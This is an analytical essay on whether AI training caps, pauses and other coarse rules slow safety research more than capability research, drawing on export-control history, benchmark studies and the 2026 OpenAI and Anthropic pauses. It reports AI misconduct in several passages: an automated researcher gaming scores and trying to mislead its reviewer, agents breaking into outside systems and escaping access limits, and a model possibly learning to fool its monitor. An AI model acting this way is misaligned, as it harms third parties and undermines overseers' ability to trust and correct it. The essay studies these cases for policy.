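Security researchers need that knowledge too. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could use it, then sends the program to the company that can fix the flaw. If the company is in another country, sending the program could count as an export. Antivirus companies with offices around the world also share information about attacks every day, often within hours.

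The original controls exempted information in the public domain. A researcher therefore needed no licence to publish a way to attack a product, but might need one to warn the manufacturer privately. Exempting published information often makes sense for science, but not when the safest course is to keep a flaw secret until somebody has fixed it.

When the US Department of Commerce proposed its version of the controls in 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. That year the computer company HP, citing the legal difficulties, withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that paid people to reveal flaws in phones so that manufacturers could fix them. The department abandoned its draft, and American officials went back to the other members to renegotiate.

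In December 2017 the members stopped applying the controls on technical knowledge to vulnerability disclosure and to the exchange of information needed to respond to a cyberattack. Vulnerability disclosure includes reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. The members also narrowed the controls on products to focus on tools that direct intrusion software, and excluded ordinary software updates. The United States adopted its own version, with further exceptions, in 2021, and it took effect in 2022.

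The amendment helped defenders, but more precise definitions can't make a government refuse a spyware sale that it wants. Italy granted the Milan company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015, after the controls had begun, and didn't withdraw it until a year later. Israel, which is not a member but follows similar lists, licensed exports by NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware governments used against journalists. In both cases officials knew what the product was for and approved its sale anyway.

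### Why some exemptions worked better

There is no good measure of how much any of these regimes reduced the danger, so we cannot calculate whether they slowed dangerous work proportionally more than protective work. Their effect on protective work is easier to see and varied with the design of the exemptions.

The intrusion-software amendment was practical because it defined protective work by an action that other people can check, namely reporting a flaw to someone responsible for fixing it. The 2014 pause instead required officials to predict what an experiment would produce and then decide whether the experiment was urgent. They could do this for 21 projects, but they could not have done it for every message that security researchers send abroad.

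An action is still an imperfect test, because somebody could report a flaw to its manufacturer and also sell it to criminals. Exempting the report does little harm, since the manufacturer learns how to fix the flaw and the sale remains illegal. But good intentions don't make a new virus created in an experiment any less dangerous if it escapes. An exemption for research intended to protect people is therefore safer in computer security than in virology.

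It also matters whether researchers are a likely source of the danger. Very little of the LSD on the street came from hospitals, so strict research licences could not have reduced recreational use much. But the 2001 anthrax spores seem to have come from a government laboratory. Exempting legitimate anthrax researchers completely would have removed the controls on the people with the best access. Background checks were a better compromise, because they addressed insider risk without requiring officials to approve each experiment.

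Exemptions often came late. Wassenaar's members took four years to correct their definition, and governments took decades to ease restrictions on psychedelic research. In the running example, suppose the dangerous capability is only two years away and a coarse rule halves the pace of both capability and safety research, so the capability arrives in four years. If safety research is exempt from the start, researchers complete 16 units of it in that time. If the exemption takes four years to arrive, they complete 8, the same as they would have completed in two years without the rule.

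Temporary restrictions also tended to last longer than intended. The 2014 pause lasted three times as long as planned, and a young scientist with one grant may leave the field in that time. When the restriction ends, the government can restore funding much faster than it can replace the scientists who left.

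## Whether safety research needs frontier models and can be told apart from capability research

An exemption for AI safety research is worth having only if the rule would otherwise take away something safety researchers need, and it works only if officials can tell safety research apart from capability research.

A cap on new training runs would affect each kind of safety research differently. Theorists don't train models, so they would lose only the help of stronger AI assistants. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour) and enough chips to run it, but they can work on an existing model. AI agents that do alignment research have to be very capable, though the models they study can be small.

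People who test for dangerous abilities depend most on frontier models, because they need to test the very model they are worried about. But a cap that stops anyone from building a stronger model also removes the need to test one. Testers lose much more under a rule that lets companies keep building stronger models for internal use but makes it harder for outsiders to examine them.

### How far behind outside researchers work

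Researchers outside the leading companies can rarely get the weights of closed models, so those who need weights use open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, up from three months in its previous estimate. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model from April 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch's capability index than GPT-5 from August 2025, but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025.

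The four-month figure is probably too low. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better, and the gap grows to six months if the open model has to score higher. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for, and companies don't always release their best closed models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, finds that the gap is almost twice what public tests show.

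The estimated gap in hacking ability is a little larger. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open model it had tested, from June 2026, was four to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap at six to seven months in October.

By these figures, outsiders would work only about half a year behind the frontier if a rule cut them off from closed models but left open ones alone. Anyone outside the companies who needs weights already works with that delay. The figures are much less useful for judging a long cap on all training, because it would stop the frontier too and researchers would lose the models that would otherwise have been built. How much that matters depends on whether methods developed on today's models work on stronger ones, which is the crux of Belrose's argument about feedback.

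### AI agents as alignment researchers

An experiment from August 2026 gives some evidence on how much safety research needs compute and stronger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in open-weight models that are very small by current standards, with about two to seven billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme.

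Five copies of Opus worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train the small model for about half an hour on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks (standard tests), and the copies shared their code and scores. Opus was not allowed to train the small model to imitate a stronger one. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

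For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that Opus had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

This research needed very little training compute. If each of the 1,601 methods used its full half-hour, they took about 800 chip-hours in total. The lowest threshold in MIRI's draft treaty equals about 2,700 hours on an H100, a chip of similar speed, so all the experiments together would fall below it. Running Opus cost about $4 an hour per copy, so a full search by five copies cost less than $1,000.

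The experiment did need a strong model to act as the researcher. A training cap introduced in 2023 would have prevented Opus 4.8 from being built, but one introduced now would leave it available. A rule against using new models in AI research would harm this kind of work more than a training cap would, unless the rule exempted safety research.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and each researcher had up to eight hours. Opus beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The score for Opus was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. In a fairer test, Opus started from a human idea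 in 30 runs and chose its own in another 30, and the human ideas made no difference.

IFP reports a similar result on an open problem in AI safety, where Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent and two human researchers improved it by 23 percent, in five to seven days. Two people are too few to represent the field.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a partly trained version of Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment test, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is closer to the problem that worries people, in which a weaker system has to help align a stronger one. But the difference in capability was small, and the test covered only the same ten faults. An outside researcher with only open models could not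 have run the experiment, because it needed an unreleased Anthropic model.

### Faults that weaker models don't show

Opus could work on these faults because people had already found ways to measure them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some faults have no benchmark, either because they are new in frontier models or because they seemed too minor in weaker ones. Others may appear only when an AI agent works on a task for days, so studying them would take many long, expensive runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

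*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic. Someone who studied only the weaker models would have underestimated the problem.

AI systems that do safety research may also produce work that looks sound but isn't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success. People and AI systems could miss the same errors and become confident that a dangerous model was safe, even if no AI had tried to deceive anyone. In the running example, some units of safety research finished before the danger arrived would then be worthless.

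Deliberate cheating was rare in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Their monitor detected it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, though it may have missed some. Mostly, Opus resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, Opus tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals.

A training cap today would therefore do little harm to research on known, measurable faults. It would do more harm to research on faults that only stronger models have, although it would also delay those models. The worst result would be a long cap followed by the sudden jump that Belrose feared.

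### A technique that served both purposes

Even if an exemption would help, officials have to decide what it covers. Their main difficulty is that safety research can also make models more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The first model then learns to produce answers that the second rates highly.

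Safety researchers helped develop this technique because it lets people give an AI system goals that are hard to write down as rules. It also made chatbots much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Ren and colleagues note that people like intelligent assistants, so a model that learns to please people may become more capable as well as better behaved.

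A safety project that also advances capability can still be worth exempting. Suppose a project adds 1 unit of safety and 2 of capability each year to the running example. Safety on arrival rises from 40 units to about 42, because the project's ratio of safety to capability, 1 to 2, is better than the existing 4 to 10. If the project adds 3 units of capability, safety on arrival falls to about 38. Either way, the danger arrives sooner, which leaves less time for learning by waiting.

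Officials would therefore need to estimate how much a project contributes to safety and how much to capability. Some of the contribution to capability may come years later, when other developers improve the project's technique, and nobody can measure that when researchers apply for an exemption.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that safety benchmark scores can rise simply because models become more capable, so work that raises them may not be safety research. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks. In the table, 100 percent means the capability and safety rankings are identical, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe.

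| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used to study how people could supervise stronger AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
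| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5 percent. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such a gain as progress on safety "safetywashing."

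The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. For example, two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy were compared on the same questions, and one had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy while the other had a 20.1 percent correlation.

These comparisons are between models, so they don't show what a particular technique does. A new training method might make a model more truthful without making it more capable, even though TruthfulQA scores usually rise with capability. To judge a method, a regulator would have to apply it to a fixed starting model and measure safety and capability before and after. Chen and colleagues did something similar, but they checked for losses of capability, whereas a regulator would mainly look for gains.

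*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10 percent on the scale above) between general capability and safe behaviour. That fits Ren and colleagues' finding that some tests of behaviour correlate with capability much less than tests of moral knowledge do.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions show something unsafe. A score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16 with that test. The second correlation had been 0.85 when only nine models had been tested, so correlations from small samples can be badly wrong, and Ren and colleagues'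 sample of 26 chat models is not large either. A company could also exploit R-Judge's official score, because a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models tested.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, tracked reasoning ability more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. A law that defined safety research by its effect on scores like BBQ accuracy would classify a lot of capability research as safety research.

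### Publishing instead of classifying

The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, so its plan for minimum compute shares relies on companies publishing what they do with their safety share.

Suppose a capability experiment costs $10 million and would give a company a $30 million advantage if its rivals never saw the results. If publication cuts that advantage to $5 million, the company loses money by running the experiment on its safety compute. Auditors then mainly have to check that the company published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

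Requiring publication can make the research less useful. If a company has to release all the code from an experiment, it may run the experiment without its best algorithms and production code, and the results may then have little bearing on the models it uses. Chen and colleagues' work illustrates this tradeoff between secrecy and relevance. Experiments on small open-weight models reveal few secrets, but an experiment on an unreleased Opus model is more relevant to Anthropic's products and gives the company more to protect.

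The project would therefore let researchers withhold some material, such as code that would reveal a model's design. They could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company published any advance in capabilities. Letting researchers withhold more would make the research more useful but also make capability work easier to hide.

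The risk that a company will use its safety compute for capability research is one reason to start with a small safety share. If customers get 70 percent of a company's compute and safety gets 5 percent, capability research has the remaining 25 percent. A company that misused its whole safety share would increase its capability compute by a fifth. If the safety share were 25 percent and the capability share 5 percent, the same misuse would multiply capability compute by six. The project suggests testing safety shares of 5 to 20 percent now, partly to work out the publication rules.

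Publication does not prevent honest safety research from producing capability gains, and it spreads those gains to every developer. Companies around the world now use reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because its inventors published it. Chinese developers could also use whatever American companies were required to publish. The project would limit the domestic requirement to safety research, but is more willing to make all AI research public under an international agreement.

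Tests for dangerous abilities are also hard to publish safely. A full account of how a tester got a model to help design a biological weapon could help a criminal. Auditors would have to let companies withhold such work, and judge whether each request to withhold it was really about safety.

In another arrangement, which the project considers about as promising, companies would keep their safety research private, while auditors checked that it really was safety research and estimated how much the company could gain from any capability insights. The government would adjust the required share based on those gains. Researchers could then use production code freely, but auditors would have to make the same difficult judgements about spillovers that publication was meant to avoid.

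## What AI rules and company pauses have done so far

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a company to get a licence before training a frontier model, so existing laws provide no direct evidence of what such a licence would do. They mostly require companies to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each temporarily stopped some of their own work, and these pauses are the closest thing so far to an experiment.

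### Laws on frontier models

The EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. Anyone who releases such a model in the EU must document how it works and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is ten times the highest limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

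California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It puts most of its duties on large companies, which must publish a safety framework, explain how they applied it to each new frontier model and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, ended up similar to California's law. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315.

| Law | What triggers it | Power to stop a training run | Treatment of research |
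|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Release of a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | None, though the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a released model | Excludes models made only for scientific research, and most research before release |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for companies with yearly revenue over $500 million | None | No general exemption, but the size limits spare almost all academic work |
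| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | None | Similar size limits; the version passed in 2025 also exempted academic research at universities |

These laws combine a coarse trigger with fairly selective duties. They apply to companies based on compute and revenue, which don't show whether a project is dangerous, but the duties mostly concern severe harm. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban, which wouldn't have stopped companies from training such models anyway.

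The European research exclusion covers most work on a model before the company releases it, whether a team is making the model stronger or looking for dangerous behaviour in it. The exclusion therefore saves safety researchers from paperwork, as critics of coarse rules wanted, but it does the same for capability researchers. One duty can begin before release, because a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the higher threshold.

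One provision of SB 53 could favour safety research. It set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that outside researchers could use. But researchers won't get any compute from it until the state pays for the machines.

No one has published a measurement of how any of these laws has affected the amount of safety or capability research. The effect would be hard to measure because the laws are new and the largest developers had written safety frameworks before they were required to. Nearly all of those developers also sell in both California and Europe, so there is no similar group of companies outside the rules to compare them with.

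The effects are probably small in both directions. A company that has to assess catastrophic risks needs people who can do it, and published results may help researchers elsewhere. But those people might have done more useful work than preparing documents. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major models, then resigned because he thought AI companies were not nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson thinks the problem is the companies' culture more than particular rules or laws. His experience is a reason to doubt that companies become safer just by producing more safety documents.

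The federal government has no comparable law. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explained after the November 2026 elections why one will be hard to pass. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, where a bill normally needs 60 votes. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported a strong AI bill, an override would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

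Wiblin thinks narrower measures could pass sooner. One would require companies to secure their models' weights against theft before training more powerful models. Unlike the laws in the table, this could stop a training run, but only at a company with poor security. Its effect on the pace of dangerous capabilities relative to safety research would depend on whether safety researchers could keep using the company's existing models.

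### Bans on new data centres

The coarsest American proposals restrict buildings and electricity instead of models. The federal bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to stop data centre construction has not become law. Bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

A pause on grid approvals, as in Texas, limits access to grid electricity. It is easier to avoid than a national construction ban because a company can build in another state or generate its own power on site.

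If companies can't add chips, growing demand from customers could cut into safety research more than capability research. The company in Gan's model uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. If its total compute stops growing and the customers' share rises to 60 percent, 40 percent is left for research. Cutting both kinds of research by the same proportion wouldn't change the balance between them. But if the company cuts capability research by a quarter, to 37.5 percent, and safety research by half, to 2.5 percent, safety on arrival in the running example would drop from 40 units to about 27, assuming research output is proportional to compute.

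IFP instead recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in the United States, because a longer American lead would give the government more time to deal with the risks of automated AI research. That argument depends on the government using the time. If the lead shrinks because companies use the extra compute to race one another, more data centres will only make those risks arrive sooner.

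Support for coarse measures may grow. Wiblin describes AI regulation so far as an attempt to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible. He expects a sufficiently shocking incident to change this, and politicians might then see interference with training as good in itself. Many of these legislators would know less about AI than the legislators who work on it now. He therefore wants experts to draft good laws in advance. Otherwise, the coarsest rules may be written when nobody has time to add exemptions.

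### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The company pauses of 2026 were much more disruptive than any of these laws. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems or got past the limits on their access.

| Date | Company | What stopped | What continued | Where people and compute went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Projects that passed a security check, one at a time | Rebuilding secure research systems |
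| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August; many uses of Astra | Smaller training runs and tests of safeguards | Alignment research, monitoring and security |
| Summer, reported on 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Other training | Security |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Additional safeguards |
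| November to at least January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model; general release of new frontier models | Smaller research projects | Safety, monitoring and security |

OpenAI paused in August because of the break-in at Hugging Face and because, after tests on 7 August, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

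Before August, OpenAI had already withdrawn an unreleased model from its own staff after it misbehaved, and built new safeguards before putting it back in use, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. An OpenAI employee said this slowed the company's internal progress. A withdrawal like that slows every project that relied on the model, including safety projects.

The August pause delayed safety research too, though presumably less than capability research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of projects had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, and safety and alignment projects had priority.

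Putting safety projects first at OpenAI is less open to abuse than a legal exemption for them would be. OpenAI knows what its own teams are doing, and a manager who mislabels a capability project as safety work gains a few weeks at most. A regulator who tried the same thing would have to deal with companies relabelling capability work as safety work.

The September pause was coarser. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, and said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Many tests for dangerous abilities require a model to use tools. If the pause applied to all of those tests, it stopped the safety work that depends most on frontier models.

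Anthropic made a similar choice in the summer, when it stopped external cyber evaluations after its models had breached three organisations during tests. The evaluations were meant to reveal danger but had become dangerous themselves. The virus experiments that the American government paused in 2014 raised the same problem.

These cases support the critics' claim that a halt to frontier work also halts safety research, but they don't show that it halts safety research more than capabilities work. Theorists and people studying weaker models could continue, while all reinforcement learning on the newest models stopped for two weeks. Neither company has published how many hours of each kind of work it lost, and without those figures nobody can calculate the two percentages that determine safety on arrival.

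By November, OpenAI had moved from emergency pauses to regular checks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. The company also prepares safety cases and trains frontier models without live internet access. It says these requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, when it needed more time. This is more selective than stopping all work on the strongest models, because a model that passes can go ahead. But OpenAI sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

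### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's pauses ended, but the monitoring it introduced during them continues. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

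OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored, not 20 percent of the company's total compute. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will not pass the cost on to customers. In August, the monitoring covered all use of Astra with tools, as well as training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

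A 20 percent overhead means that a project with a fixed compute budget can do about a sixth less work. This safety overhead is coarse because it applies to both capability training and safety evaluation. It probably still slows capability research more, since reinforcement learning with tools needs far more compute than most safety research. Some safety projects, such as theory or interpretability work on weaker models, don't have this overhead.

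Monitoring also shows how models misbehave, but how developers use that knowledge can be risky. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asking whether OpenAI might be teaching a model to fool the monitor if it removes only the attempts in which it catches the model hacking and then continues training. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company was trying to be careful about this but still had many details to settle. If the model did learn to fool the monitor, using more compute for monitoring would leave people with less reliable knowledge of the model.

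### Where the people and compute went

A pause improves relative pace most if it moves resources from capability research to safety research. OpenAI did shift resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath that "a lot of compute" had gone to alignment research and to the new monitoring systems.

Some reports put the shift at 5 to 10 percent of OpenAI's compute, but that figure is best treated as unconfirmed. Altman gives no percentage in the remarks Mowshowitz quotes. The Deep View's summary of the interview, *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, doesn't give one either, though it adds that researchers moved along with the compute.

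It would matter a great deal if it were right, because safety research starts with 5 percent of compute in Gan's model, and another 5 to 10 percentage points would double or triple its share. But Altman was talking about alignment research and monitoring combined. If most of the compute went to monitoring, the company became better at catching misbehaviour in its current models without necessarily learning much about how to align stronger ones.

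OpenAI's record is a reason to ask for figures. In 2023 it publicly promised 20 percent of the compute it then had to a team working on superintelligence alignment. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the company never kept the promise and repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. It has since lost more safety staff. Robinson resigned in the same week that the company dismissed three safety researchers.

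Anthropic has given more detail about people than about compute. According to Fortune (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. The move began months before Anthropic reported its summer pause, so the pause can't have caused all of it. Moving product engineers also would not necessarily have slowed capability research.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a clearer case. The company postponed pretraining from November to January. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to working on safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Anthropic also put sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 security weaknesses in its systems.

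Much of this is security work, which may prevent a disaster but adds less to knowledge about alignment. The transfers would raise safety on arrival more if the engineers learned something that also applied to the next generation of models.

Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of it, though by no means all. The company may therefore have better methods when pretraining starts in January than it would have had in November, which would be a very small example of the jump after a pause.

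### Why the pauses are weak evidence about laws

The pauses show that large AI companies can stop particular kinds of work quickly and move staff within months, which a sceptic could have doubted before 2026. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government ordered companies to stop.

One reason is that the companies chose when to pause. A training run whose agents break into other people's computers exposes the company to lawsuits and may produce a model it can't sell. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI stopped for these reasons, purely out of self-interest. Companies also interrupt training for ordinary technical reasons. Anthropic once had to rewind the training of its Mythos model because of an alignment mistake.

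A legal pause would apply even if a company wanted to continue, so its managers would have a reason to look for loopholes, relabel projects or build up data for a fast restart, as the AI Futures Project fears. They have much less reason to do so during a voluntary pause, since they can end it whenever they like.

The pauses were also too short to change the relative pace much. If every developer in the running example stopped capability research for six weeks and doubled its safety research during that time, safety on arrival would rise from 40 units to about 41. If only one company paused, and it did a quarter of each kind of research, safety on arrival would rise to 40.2. Altman expected the August pause to affect later models but not the next ones, and OpenAI began to release Astra in early September.

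Even a short delay can use up much of a company's lead over its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. The company therefore loses much more than the world gains in safety, which helps explain why voluntary pauses are short.

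Rivals did not stop at the same time. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. We can therefore learn little from these pauses about a rule that binds everyone, because a common rule is supposed to remove the fear of falling behind. If anything, companies might be willing to wait longer under such a rule than they did on their own.

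Almost all of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves, which benefit from appearing careful. Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The announcement may still be true, and a delay could just as well have worried investors. But nobody outside the company has published a check of how much work stopped.

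Companies can also interpret their own rules in their favor. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its policy required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said this model had not shown it could do (Fortune, 2026). A court or regulator could have settled the meaning of a law, but because the policy was voluntary, OpenAI decided what it meant.

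Mowshowitz thinks a sceptic could reasonably expect OpenAI's August measures to add little to what the company would have had to do anyway. He still considers them a substantial step forward, even without a way to verify their effect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune, calls the pauses a good first step but wants predictable and verifiable pacing across all frontier companies. He also says the companies still seem to lack serious preventative controls, which would mean they had not yet used the extra time well.

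Better evidence may come from outside assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, checking whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from them but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

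The arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The assessments also concentrate on alignment and safeguards. To learn whether a pause slowed capability research more than safety research, assessors would need different records, showing how much compute and staff time each received before, during and after the pause.
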